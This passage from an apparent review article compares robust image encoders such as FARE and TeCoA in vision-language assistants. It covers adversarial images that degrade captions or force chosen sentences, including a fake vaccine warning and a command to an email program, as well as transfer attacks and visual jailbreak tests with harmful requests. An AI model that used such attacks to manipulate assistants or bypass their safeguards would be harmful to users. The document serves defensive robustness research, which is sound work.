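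As in classification, FARE looks best when compared with an encoder of similar clean performance. In LLaVA, FARE⁴ beats TeCoA² on all four datasets, on clean images and at both attack radii, often by a large margin under attack. On COCO at 4/255, for example, FARE⁴ scores 40.9 and TeCoA² scores 30.3.

The results are more mixed in OpenFlamingo. FARE² has a higher average than TeCoA² on clean images (51.4 to 46.4) and at 2/255 (19.7 to 17.9), but at 4/255 TeCoA² leads by 13.3 to 11.9 and is ahead on every dataset. More than half of that gap comes from VQAv2, where TeCoA² scores 20.5% and FARE² 17.2%. With 500 images, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference may be partly chance. But it fits the classification results, where FARE² loses accuracy faster than TeCoA² beyond the radius used to train both. FARE⁴ does slightly better than TeCoA² both on clean images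 (47.5 to 46.4) and at 4/255 (14.3 to 13.3).

None of these encoders makes an assistant reliable under attack, and an attacker with full access can still spoil most descriptions. LLaVA with FARE⁴ loses 60% of its COCO score at 4/255, and its TextVQA accuracy falls from 27.6% to 10.9%.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

An attack that makes an assistant output text chosen by the attacker is more dangerous than one that only makes its description of an image wrong. The attacker could send users to a fraudulent website or, if the assistant can send emails, make it send one. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output each of six sentences, including a false warning about vaccines, an insult and a command to an email program. They used 25 images per sentence and 10,000 steps of APGD.

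All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP at both 2/255 and 4/255. At 2/255, none succeeded against the four robust encoders. At 4/255, 5 of 150 succeeded against TeCoA², 3 against FARE², and none against TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴.

The attack may still be possible despite zero successes in 150 attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 150 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is 2%. For any single sentence, with only 25 attempts, the limit is 11%. The choice of sentence matters, since five of the eight successes against the weaker encoders came from the advice to sell one's stocks. An attacker who can try many pictures could succeed even at a low rate. At a true rate of 1%, trying 100 pictures would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

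Two other groups ran similar attacks at 4/255. Hossain and Imteaj made 100 attempts on each encoder with five sentences, and Malik and colleagues made 75 with three. FARE⁴ resisted all of them. Pooling the three experiments lowers the upper limit for FARE⁴ to about 0.9%, though some sentences appeared in more than one experiment. There is also fairly good evidence that the larger training radius helps. The attacks succeeded in 8 of 300 attempts on TeCoA² and FARE² combined, but never on TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The results do not show whether TeCoA or FARE is more robust.

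These limits hold only for the attack tested. When Schlarmann and colleagues cut the number of steps from 10,000 to 500, the attack's success rate against the original CLIP at 2/255 dropped from 100% to 59.3%. The shorter attack would have made an undefended encoder look partly robust, and a stronger attack than theirs might likewise expose weaknesses in FARE⁴.

Some attacks that failed to produce the exact sentence still changed what LLaVA described. One attack used a photograph of a man in a red jacket skiing down a hill and aimed for the sentence about stocks. LLaVA with FARE⁴ then described a man standing in front of a computer screen, and with TeCoA⁴ it gave nearly the same description. The attack seems to have moved the image some way towards the sentence's subject. In other examples, FARE⁴'s captions stayed closer to the picture than TeCoA⁴'s. LLaVA described a yellow train as a train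 with FARE⁴ but as a bus at a gas station with TeCoA⁴. Hossain and Imteaj measured the same tendency in their own attacks, in which captions scored 75.3 with FARE⁴ and 64.4 with TeCoA⁴.

### Images made for the original encoder

Adversarial images transfer between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo when both use the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues showed the same images to assistants with robust encoders. The table gives each assistant's COCO scores on images made at 4/255 to attack the other assistant with its original encoder.

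| Assistant that sees the images | Original CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 25.5 | 102.5 | 115.9 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |

The attack had practically no effect on any robust encoder. In LLaVA, the scores were a few points above the clean ones, presumably because the 500 attacked images are a little easier to caption than the full dataset. Since all four encoders resist these images, the one with the best clean performance does best. FARE² is therefore a better choice than FARE⁴ for a developer who worries only about adversarial images made using ordinary CLIP.

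This protection holds only if the attacker doesn't prepare images on the robust encoder, and the weights of the FARE encoders are public. Malik and colleagues made images at 4/255 against LLaVA with FARE⁴. The images reduced that model's COCO score to 35.4 and the score of LLaVA with the original CLIP from 126.5 to 88.8. An attacker who might face either encoder could therefore do better by preparing images on FARE⁴. If many products adopted the same FARE encoder, images made against one would probably work on the others.

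### What users lose on ordinary images

Most images given to an assistant are not attacked, so the loss of performance on ordinary images may matter more than the gain in robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this loss in LLaVA on object recognition, science questions and reading.

| Encoder in LLaVA | POPE (F1) | Science questions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.5 | 64.5% | 37.1% |
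| TeCoA² | 75.9 | 61.1% | 24.1% |
| FARE² | 80.8 | 63.4% | 31.9% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 72.2 | 59.9% | 20.7% |
| FARE⁴ | 76.3 | 62.3% | 27.6% |

POPE tests whether assistants report objects that aren't in a picture. Its three versions choose the absent objects at random, from objects common across the dataset, or, in the adversarial version, from objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as a knife where there is a fork. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more than FARE does.

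Most of this loss probably comes from LLaVA overlooking objects that are there, rather than hallucinating absent ones. Both errors lower the F1 score, but an assistant that invented objects from context should do especially badly on the adversarial version. The gap between the random and adversarial versions is similar for all three encoders, at 3.3 points with the original CLIP, 3.1 with TeCoA⁴ and 3.8 with FARE⁴. If LLaVA never reported an absent object in the random version, its F1 score would be 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of present objects that it finds. Its scores in that version would then mean that it finds 75% of them with the original CLIP (F1 of 85.9), 64% with FARE⁴ (77.8) and 58% with TeCoA⁴ (73.3). In one published example, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answers that there are no people in an image of a crowd.

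The science questions come from ScienceQA, a benchmark that gives an explanation of a concept, a question and an image. LLaVA's score drops by 2.2 points with FARE⁴ and by 4.6 with TeCoA⁴. Schlarmann and colleagues infer that FARE leaves LLaVA's ability to reason intact, which may be true because the language model is unchanged. But the benchmark is a poor test of the encoder. With TeCoA⁴, LLaVA loses nearly a quarter of its COCO score but only 7% of its ScienceQA score, which suggests that it can answer many of the questions from the text.

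The assistant's ability to read text in images suffers most. With FARE⁴, it loses 26% of the original CLIP's accuracy on TextVQA, compared with 11% of its score on COCO and 8% on VQAv2. With TeCoA⁴, the loss on TextVQA is 44%. Letters consist of thin strokes, and an encoder that learns to ignore small pixel changes may well lose some of them. Training on ImageNet doesn't help, because few of its images require reading. Developers whose assistants handle receipts, forms or screenshots should test this first.

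A larger language model does not make up for the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues put the same encoders into the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and measured clean performance. The original CLIP's COCO score rose from 115.5 to 119.1, while FARE⁴'s went from 102.4 to 101.4 and TeCoA⁴'s stayed at about 88. The encoders ranked in the same order on every dataset. One would expect this if the robust encoders fail to pass on some details of the picture.

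LLaVA also usually handles poor-quality photographs worse with FARE⁴ than with the original CLIP. In the tests by Malik and colleagues that also covered snow and low contrast, going from light to heavy fog cut LLaVA's COCO score by 14% with the original CLIP and by 84% with FARE⁴. For motion blur, the losses were 22% and 61%. Random noise cut the score by 34% with the original and 56% with FARE⁴, although FARE⁴ had trained on images with altered pixels. The heaviest noise changes pixels by far more than 4/255, and its pattern is very different from that of an attack. FARE⁴ held up slightly better than the original only under JPEG compression and a mild elastic distortion.

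### Conflicting clean scores for Sim-CLIP

Hossain and Imteaj report that their encoder, Sim-CLIP, avoids nearly all of these losses. In their follow-up paper, which calls the encoder Sim-CLIP+, they tested two versions of LLaVA with different language models on clean images. Replacing the original encoder raised the COCO score from 121.9 to 122.3 in one version and lowered it from 118.9 to 115.3 in the other. Accuracy on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, rose in both. But in *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues measured a COCO score of 106.8 for Sim-CLIP⁴, compared with 126.5 for the original CLIP.

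The table collects the published COCO scores on clean images.

| Source | Language model | Original CLIP | FARE⁴ | Sim-CLIP⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 115.5 | 102.4 | – |
| Hossain and Imteaj, *Sim-CLIP* | Vicuna-7B | 121.9 | 119.4 | 122.3 |
| Hossain and Imteaj, follow-up | Llama-2-13B | 121.9 | – | 122.3 |
| Hossain and Imteaj, follow-up | Vicuna-7B | 118.9 | – | 115.3 |
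| Malik and colleagues, *Robust-LLaVA* | Vicuna-7B | 126.5 | 117.3 | 106.8 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026 study | Vicuna-7B | 121.3 | 108.7 | 106.8 |

Differences in test images and resolution can explain why the original CLIP's scores range from 115.5 to 126.5, but not why the results for Sim-CLIP⁴ conflict. Sim-CLIP⁴ gets its lowest score in the same test where the original CLIP gets its highest.

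FARE⁴ is a useful check because three groups measured it. Its score drops 11% from the original CLIP's in its inventors' tests and 7% or 10% in the two studies by Malik and colleagues, but only 2% in the tests by Hossain and Imteaj. TeCoA⁴ shows the same discrepancy, with a drop of 24% in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues and 10% in those by Hossain and Imteaj. In the *Sim-CLIP* paper, FARE² even beats the original CLIP, 123.5 to 121.9, although the text describes the original as more accurate on clean inputs. The drops in Hossain and Imteaj's tests are therefore small for every robust encoder, so Sim-CLIP's loss function can't be the reason.

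Some of the follow-up's numbers are also doubtful. *Sim-CLIP* reports 121.9 on COCO and 57.3% on OKVQA for the original CLIP in LLaVA with Vicuna-7B. The follow-up reports the same two scores for LLaVA with Llama-2-13B, a different and larger language model, and lower scores with Vicuna-7B. Its Sim-CLIP scores with Llama-2-13B also match numbers from the earlier paper, which reports 122.3 on COCO for Sim-CLIP⁴ and 60.3% on OKVQA for Sim-CLIP². Someone probably copied results into the wrong row. If so, the only new measurement is the one with Vicuna-7B, which shows a loss of 3% on COCO.

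The critics' figures are also flawed. Malik and colleagues say in 2026 that they retrained FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ for a higher image resolution. Their scores for FARE⁴ and the original CLIP differ from those in *Robust-LLaVA*, but their Sim-CLIP⁴ scores are identical to the second decimal on every dataset. The Sim-CLIP⁴ scores must come from a single measurement, so at least one of the two comparisons uses baselines measured under different conditions. Depending on which baseline is right, Sim-CLIP⁴ loses 12% or 16% of the original CLIP's COCO score.

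Part of the disagreement may come from real differences between encoders. Sim-CLIP's loss does not keep the new encoder close to the original, so two training runs could end at different distances from CLIP. A retrained version might therefore fit LLaVA's connector worse than the one its inventors used. This would explain why Sim-CLIP⁴ does worse than FARE⁴ in the tests by Malik and colleagues, but not why FARE⁴ scores unusually high in the *Sim-CLIP* paper.

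On balance, a loss of more than 10% is more credible than no loss. Malik and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, and their measurements agree with those of FARE's inventors on the encoder both groups tested. Hossain and Imteaj did not test TextVQA, where robust encoders usually lose the most. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Sim-CLIP⁴ scored 24.9% on TextVQA, little more than half the original CLIP's accuracy.

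### Newer assistants

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo date from 2023, but researchers still rely on them. The 2026 study by Malik and colleagues used only these two, and the tests of AdPO, DAFT and TRAG used LLaVA. The developers of many assistants from 2025 and 2026 instead train the image encoder together with the language model, or start from an encoder other than CLIP.

The public FARE and TeCoA weights do not work as plug-in replacements in such systems. FARE² gives an image roughly the same vector as OpenAI's CLIP. If joint training has changed the assistant's encoder, the connector has been trained on different vectors, and replacing the encoder would undo part of that training. If the assistant's encoder has a different architecture, the replacement's vectors may not even have the number of coordinates the connector requires.

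The weakness persists in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba whose encoder is not CLIP. When Nie and colleagues attacked it to test R-Adapt, its scores without a defence fell to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering. An undefended LLaVA scored far lower in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, but this doesn't show that Qwen3-VL is more robust, because the attacks by Nie and colleagues seem to have been weak throughout their paper.

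Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the assistant is fully trained. The developer would use a frozen copy of the assistant's own encoder as the target instead of the original CLIP, and would leave the connector and language model unchanged. TeCoA is harder to adapt because it needs a text encoder whose embeddings match the image encoder's, and joint training with a language model does not maintain that match.

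The suggestion is sensible, and LORE's experiments with DINOv2 show that FARE's loss can make an encoder other than CLIP more robust, at least for classification. Schlarmann and colleagues expect it to take little extra computation. But each assistant would need its own training run, and only someone with access to its weights could do it. Choosing what the loss should preserve could also be harder. Preserving the class token was enough for LLaVA, even though its connector reads the patch vectors. Qwen3-VL passes features from several layers of its encoder to the language model, and a loss on a single output of the last layer may not preserve all of them. Preserving every vector that the language model receives would be safer but would take more computation.

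## How far the results depend on the strength of the attack

A score under attack reflects only the failures that the attack found. The true robust score for a photograph is the lowest quality of the assistant's answers across all altered images within the radius. An attack returns one of those images, and the quality of the answer to it can't be lower than that minimum, so measured robustness is an upper bound. For the same reason, an attacker's measured success rate is a lower bound. Running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each photograph brings the score closer to the true one, but the remaining gap can't be determined from the score alone.

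### The APGD ensemble

Attacking an assistant is slow because each step backpropagates through a language model with billions of parameters. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore built the APGD ensemble, which runs fast attacks on every image and then runs the slow one only on images where the fast attacks failed.

The early attacks, one for each human caption or answer, run at half precision (16 bits per number). After each attack, the ensemble drops the images that score below its threshold, which for captions is less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal score. Captioning images still at or above the threshold after all five attacks get a last attack at single precision (32 bits), which starts from the most damaging perturbation so far.

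Skipping further attacks on images whose scores have already fallen below a threshold saves time and makes the evaluation only slightly less accurate. On COCO the threshold is 10 CIDEr points. An image dropped at 9 might have fallen to 0 under further attack, so the reported average can be too high by at most 10 points, and probably by much less.

The last stage needs higher precision because rounding can stall an attack. Half-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, an eighth of 1/255, so rounding may erase the small steps APGD takes near the end. Very small gradients can also round to zero.

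Schlarmann and colleagues compared the ensemble with the single APGD attack that Schlarmann and Hein had used in 2023. They ran both against OpenFlamingo, on 200 images per dataset.

| Encoder and radius | COCO, single attack | COCO, ensemble | VQAv2, single attack | VQAv2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Original CLIP, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.5% | 4.1% |
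| FARE⁴, 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 | 38.0% | 26.3% |
| FARE⁴, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 29.8% | 21.4% |

With FARE⁴, OpenFlamingo scores 74.1 on clean COCO images. At a radius of 2/255, it seems to keep about nine tenths of that score under the single attack and about two fifths under the ensemble. Switching from the single attack to the ensemble lowered the score by 37.5 points, three times as much as doubling the radius did under the single attack.

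The single attack misses most of FARE⁴'s failures, even though it reduces the original CLIP's score to 5.7. Researchers often check an attack by confirming that it breaks an undefended model, but that check would not reveal this weakness.

The single attack already ran at single precision and took over five hours on average, while the ensemble took 40 minutes. So neither precision nor computing time can explain the difference, which probably comes from using several captions. An attack on "a man riding a wave" alone may push the assistant towards "a surfer in the ocean", which still earns points because it matches another of the human captions.

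### Iterations

The number of iterations matters most when the attacker's task is hard. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force chosen sentences from undefended LLaVA at 2/255, cutting the iterations from 10,000 to 500 lowered the success rate from 100% to 59.3%. The shorter attack still produced the insult on all 25 images, but produced the command to an email program on only 7. Testing only that command with 500 iterations would have made the undefended model appear to resist 72% of attacks. At 4/255, where the attacker can change the image more, 500 iterations were enough for all six sentences.

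### Beyond the training radius

Malik and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaVA at 8/255, twice the radius used to train FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴. They used both a single APGD attack (100 iterations at half precision, with one human caption or answer) and the ensemble of attacks. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The two AdvXL encoders were adversarially pretrained on web-scale data.

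| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, single APGD | Captions, ensemble | Questions, single APGD | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 5.1 | 1.1 | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 39.0 | 13.0 | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 30.3 | 11.2 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 54.7 | 32.9 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 64.1 | 41.6 | 32.5% | 25.9% |

The attack again matters more than the radius. Under single APGD, FARE⁴'s captioning score falls by 16 points when the radius doubles from 4/255 to 8/255. Switching to the ensemble at 8/255 lowers it by another 26 points.

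A weak attack can also make a defence look less effective than it is. On VQAv2, a single APGD attack at 8/255 leaves the original CLIP with 26.3% accuracy and FARE⁴ with 35.7%, so FARE seems to add only 9 points. The ensemble reduces the original CLIP to 0% and FARE⁴ to 19.1%, so the difference is about 19 points.

A weak attack can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported that changes to the prompt, such as a warning that someone may have tampered with the image, made undefended assistants more robust to single APGD. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble, the gains were marginal.

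The success of attacks that force a chosen sentence also depends heavily on the radius. FARE⁴ resisted every attempt by Schlarmann and colleagues at 4/255, but when Malik and colleagues attacked it at 8/255, also with 10,000 iterations, the attacks largely succeeded. AdvXLCLIP-L still suppressed them. FARE⁴'s failure at 8/255 is unsurprising, because its training only penalises the effects of changes up to 4/255. It therefore protects users against changes they would hardly notice, but offers little protection against an attacker willing to leave slightly visible traces. Jailbreak tests allow far larger changes, up to 64/255.

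### Whether the ranking changes

The stronger attack lowers every score in the table. The models' ranking on captioning stays the same, but the gaps between models change considerably. Under the ensemble, FARE⁴ keeps a third of its single-APGD captioning score, while AdvXLCLIP-L keeps two thirds. On question answering, FARE⁴ and AdvXL-H are level under single APGD but 7 points apart under the ensemble. From the single-APGD scores alone, a reader would conclude that AdvXL-H's large-scale pretraining did not help with question answering.

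When two encoders score similarly, changing the attack can reverse their ranking. FARE⁴ has a higher question-answering average than Sim-CLIP⁴ under both attacks, but without VizWiz, it leads by 0.7 points under single APGD and trails by 2.1 under the ensemble. Both differences are small, and it is unclear under what conditions Malik and colleagues measured Sim-CLIP⁴, so neither encoder has a clear advantage.

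The attack radius is the only aspect of attack strength known to change whether TeCoA or FARE is more robust. FARE² keeps up with TeCoA² within their training radius but is less robust beyond it, except in LLaVA, while FARE⁴ keeps up with TeCoA⁴ at both 2/255 and 4/255. This pattern suggests that TeCoA⁴ might be more robust than FARE⁴ at 8/255, but Malik and colleagues did not test TeCoA, so their results can't show whether it is. Schlarmann and colleagues did not run the single attack on TeCoA, so it is unknown whether using the ensemble instead lowers one method's robustness more than the other's.

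In the literature, the large reversals in ranking under stronger attacks occur with methods whose robustness seems to depend on hidden gradients. TGA-ZSR, for example, ranks first under PGD but last or nearly last under stronger attacks.

### Robust encoders as a source of attacks

An attacker who can't access an assistant can prepare images on a public encoder and hope that they also work against the assistant. *VEAttack* found in 2025 that images made against TeCoA or FARE encoders usually harm other assistants more than images made against the original CLIP do, except when the assistant itself uses the original CLIP. This was also true of assistants whose encoders are not OpenAI's CLIP. A plausible explanation is that a robust encoder is not affected by faint patterns that exploit one model's quirks, so an image that fools it has to change features that other models also rely on.

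Adversarial images made against a robust encoder do not always transfer well to other models. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA with the original CLIP images made at 8/255 against FARE⁴, its COCO score fell from 126.5 to 44.9. Images made against AdvXL-H lowered it only to 111.8. Part of the transfer probably comes from similarity between the encoders, since FARE⁴ is a lightly modified CLIP and AdvXL-H is not.

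Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested a related question with a plan fixed in advance. They attacked six encoders with images aimed at a chosen ImageNet class, then used an ordinary ImageNet classifier that had played no part in the attack to measure how much evidence of that class the images contained. For comparison, an even blend of the original picture and a real picture of that class scored 5.37.

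At an attack strength of 4/255, images made against any of the six encoders scored below 0.4, which is negligible. At 64/255, where the changes to the images are obvious, images made against TeCoA scored 5.24. That was 4.45 more than images made against the original CLIP, while images made against FARE scored 2.60 more than the original. We can't conclude from these scores that TeCoA is the more dangerous encoder to release, because the TeCoA checkpoint was trained at 1/255 and the FARE checkpoint at 4/255.

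Yang and Zhou also tried longer attacks, which raised the attacked encoder's similarity score. But the independent classifier detected no more evidence of the target than with shorter attacks, and sometimes less. An attack can therefore become stronger against one model without becoming stronger against others.

The finding means that releasing a robust encoder protects its users from images made on the original CLIP but puts everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can use it to make images that transfer better to other models. This is a weak reason to keep new encoders secret today, since FARE, TeCoA and AdvXL weights are already public and researchers need open weights to find the flaws in a defence. But it is a good reason for developers to test how well attacks on a new encoder transfer before publishing it. *VEAttack* lists protection against such transfer as an unsolved problem.

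### A checklist for comparing papers

Two robustness scores are comparable only if the tests behind them are. A reader can check five things:

- The radius, in training and in testing. Both methods should have trained at the same one, and a test beyond it answers a different question from a test within it.
- The attack. For classifiers, it should include at least the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, and for assistants it should use several captions or answers per image.
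- The number of iterations. Ten are too few for a final test, and a careful paper shows that adding more barely changes the score.
- The resolution. Schlarmann and colleagues attack CIFAR10 pictures at their original 32 × 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 colour values to change. Someone who enlarges the pictures to 224 × 224 first has 150,528. In assistants, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ at 336 × 336 pixels, so their scores should not be set beside those of the original 224-pixel encoder.
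- The sample size. A score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points with 500 images and 3.5 with 200.

Schlarmann and colleagues' two main comparisons of TeCoA and FARE, one in classification and one in assistants, meet all five conditions. They invented FARE, so independent confirmation is valuable, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* provides some for classification. It trained TeCoA with the newer recipe, after confirming that the recipe consistently improved TeCoA, and used both APGD attacks. However, its ablations seem to use fewer than 100 images for at least one dataset. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* also used APGD, at 2/255 and 4/255, and found that TeCoA did better on the classes it was trained on, while FARE did better on new ones.

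Several papers that put TeCoA ahead used weak attacks. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) attacked encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. TeCoA⁴ scored 11.8% against FARE⁴'s 5.5% on CIFAR10, and 31.9% against 17.7% on STL-10, another set of everyday objects. *ATAC* (2025) used the same attack and took its baselines from the Tiny-ImageNet experiments of Xing and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence about the two methods. A stronger attack would lower all of these scores by unknown amounts. TeCoA may well keep its lead, since it also led under AutoAttack in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, but the result would still apply only to encoders trained on a small dataset.

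## Whether robust encoders resist visual jailbreaks

Visual jailbreaks, images that get an assistant to comply with harmful requests, differ from the attacks used to train robust encoders. The training attacks alter one picture by at most 4/255 to shift its embedding or change its class. A jailbreaker is usually the assistant's user and doesn't need to hide the changes, so researchers test limits from 16/255 to 128/255. The jailbreaker also reuses one image with many requests. The attack succeeds if the assistant complies in any wording, unlike attacks that must force an exact sentence.

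Some jailbreak images work through a perturbation, a pixel pattern that looks to a person like noise over a photograph. Others openly show harmful text or a harmful scene. Adversarial fine-tuning trains an encoder to ignore perturbations, but not to ignore content that is plainly visible.

### Forty harmful requests

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with an attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2023. They made attack images separately against each encoder and paired them with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many of the requests the attack succeeded on.

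| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

LLaVA complies with about a third of the requests even without an attack, whichever encoder it uses. At 16/255, the adversarial image added 12 successes to that baseline with the original CLIP, 2 with FARE⁴ and none with TeCoA⁴. At 64/255, it added 24, 10 and 9, respectively. The robust encoders therefore removed nearly all of the image's effect at the smallest radius and about three fifths of it at the largest, which is 16 times the radius they were trained at.

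The protection also varied with the type of request. Of the 40 requests, 11 asked for attacks on people's identity, such as hateful text about a group. With TeCoA⁴, LLaVA complied with 3 of these without an attack and 10 under attack at 64/255. With FARE⁴, the number rose from 3 to 9. These requests account for most of the increase at that radius, which is unsurprising because the attack optimises the image to make hateful text more likely. The robust encoders protected much better against the 13 requests about crime. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 9 of these when using the original CLIP, 2 when using FARE⁴ and 1 when using TeCoA⁴.

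Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that TeCoA and FARE are equally effective, but 40 requests are too few to establish that. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 14 successes out of 40 (35%) is 22% to 50%, or 9 to 20 requests. If the two encoders had faced separate samples of 40 requests, their scores would have to differ by eight or nine before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using the same requests for both makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but the scores never differ by more than two, so the test doesn't show whether either method is better.

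The interval covers only the variation from sampling requests. All the requests in a condition share one adversarial image, and another image made the same way might do better or worse. As in captioning, a weak attack also makes a defence look more robust than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and warn that it "might overestimate robustness", since better jailbreak attacks may follow.

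### Images made on the original encoder

In September 2024, Hossain and Imteaj published a less favourable result for FARE, from tests of their own encoder, Sim-CLIP, under the name Sim-CLIP+. They used the same attack to make two images, one at 16/255 and one at 128/255, on a LLaVA with Llama-2-13B as its language model. They seem to have reused these images for every encoder and for a second LLaVA with Vicuna-7B. They paired each image with 100 prompts chosen to draw toxic replies, and an automatic classifier scored the replies for six kinds of toxicity.

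The comparison included two defences that do not modify the encoder. JailGuard alters the input in several ways and checks whether the assistant's answers change. DiffPure adds noise to the image and reconstructs a clean version with an image generator. The table gives average toxicity, where lower is better.

| Defence | Llama-2, 16/255 | Llama-2, 128/255 | Vicuna, 16/255 | Vicuna, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
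| None (original CLIP) | 20.8 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| JailGuard | 15.0 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| DiffPure, stronger setting | 17.4 | 15.2 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| FARE⁴ | 21.0 | 15.2 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 14.1 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 23.4 |

FARE⁴ does not appear to reduce toxicity with Llama-2 at 16/255, where its score of 21.0 is slightly worse than the original CLIP's 20.8, but it halves toxicity at 128/255. It also reduces toxicity with Vicuna at both radii, although the published table marks the fall from 30.3 to 26.4 with an upward arrow.

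The figure of 20.8 is doubtful. Each average covers seven percentages, one for each kind of toxicity and one for replies with at least one kind. The seven published numbers for the original CLIP in this condition average 21.4, which would put FARE⁴ slightly ahead. The same row also lists 48% of replies as toxic but only 43% as having any toxic attribute, which is impossible.

Chance could also produce a gap of this size. With 100 prompts, the difference between two encoders in the share of replies with a toxic attribute has a standard error of about 7 points. At 16/255 with Llama-2, that share was 43% for the original CLIP, 48% for FARE⁴ and 34% for Sim-CLIP+⁴, so neither robust encoder clearly differed from the original. At 128/255, the shares were 62%, 36% and 34%, so both robust encoders clearly helped. FARE⁴ did worse under the small perturbation than under the large one, which suggests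 that its result at 16/255 was partly bad luck.

Another possibility is that the image at 16/255 had little effect to begin with. Hossain and Imteaj give no scores for an unaltered picture, but the results at 128/255 suggest what they might be. With Llama-2, all four defences in the table end between 14.2 and 16.4, although they work in very different ways. The simplest explanation is that each removes most of the image's influence and that the toxic prompts alone produce a score of about 15. If so, the image at 16/255 added only about 6 points with the original CLIP, leaving little for a defence to remove. In the test by Schlarmann and colleagues, by contrast, an image at the same radius doubled the number of successes.

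The two papers also measured different outcomes. A reply can be toxic without helping anyone do harm, and polite but dangerous instructions may score low for toxicity. The papers used different language models and prompts too. Because of these differences, FARE⁴'s result at 16/255 is not strong evidence against the earlier test.

Hossain and Imteaj ran a second perturbation attack, also at 16/255, with images made on another assistant, MiniGPT-4. They used 25 harmful requests. With Llama-2, the attack success rate was 28.0% for the original CLIP, 18.3% for FARE⁴ and 15.0% for Sim-CLIP+⁴. With Vicuna, the rates were 34.0%, 24.0% and 19.3%. The results are encouraging for both robust encoders, but each request accounts for 4 percentage points, so Sim-CLIP+⁴'s lead over FARE⁴ amounts to about one request. The published margins of error, between 0.1 and 0.5 points, are far too small for a sample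 of this size. Hossain and Imteaj also used MiniGPT-4 to judge whether the replies were harmful, and it may not be reliable for this.

### Images made for each assistant

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports a larger test, in which Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 toxic prompts and ran Qi and colleagues' attack directly on each assistant. They counted a reply as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

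| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXL-H | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXL-G | 139 | 137 | 231 |

FARE⁴ halves the number of toxic replies at 16/255 and gives no protection at 128/255. Hossain and Imteaj found the reverse pattern with Llama-2, probably because the researchers made their images differently. Hossain and Imteaj made theirs on a single assistant, apparently with the original encoder. Images made that way barely affect robust encoders in captioning tests, and a larger radius may not change this, because the larger changes still exploit the original encoder's weaknesses. When the attacker targets FARE⁴ itself, a larger radius allows changes that FARE⁴ wasn't trained to resist. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked each encoder separately, and their results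 fit this explanation: FARE⁴'s protection weakened between 32/255 and 64/255.

*Robust-LLaVA* describes its main table as a test at 128/255, but the table contains the numbers that the appendix gives for 64/255. This mistake hides the failure at 128/255, because the table lists 299 toxic replies for FARE⁴ instead of 626 and shows both FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ as safer than the original CLIP.

FARE⁴'s count of harmful replies at 128/255 is 85 higher than the original CLIP's, but this is weak evidence that FARE⁴ makes an assistant more dangerous. Every image within 16/255 of a photograph is also within 64/255 of it, so a perfect attack would do at least as well at the larger radius. Yet the original CLIP's count falls from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. The attack evidently doesn't find the most harmful image, and its success can vary by 70 replies or more for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

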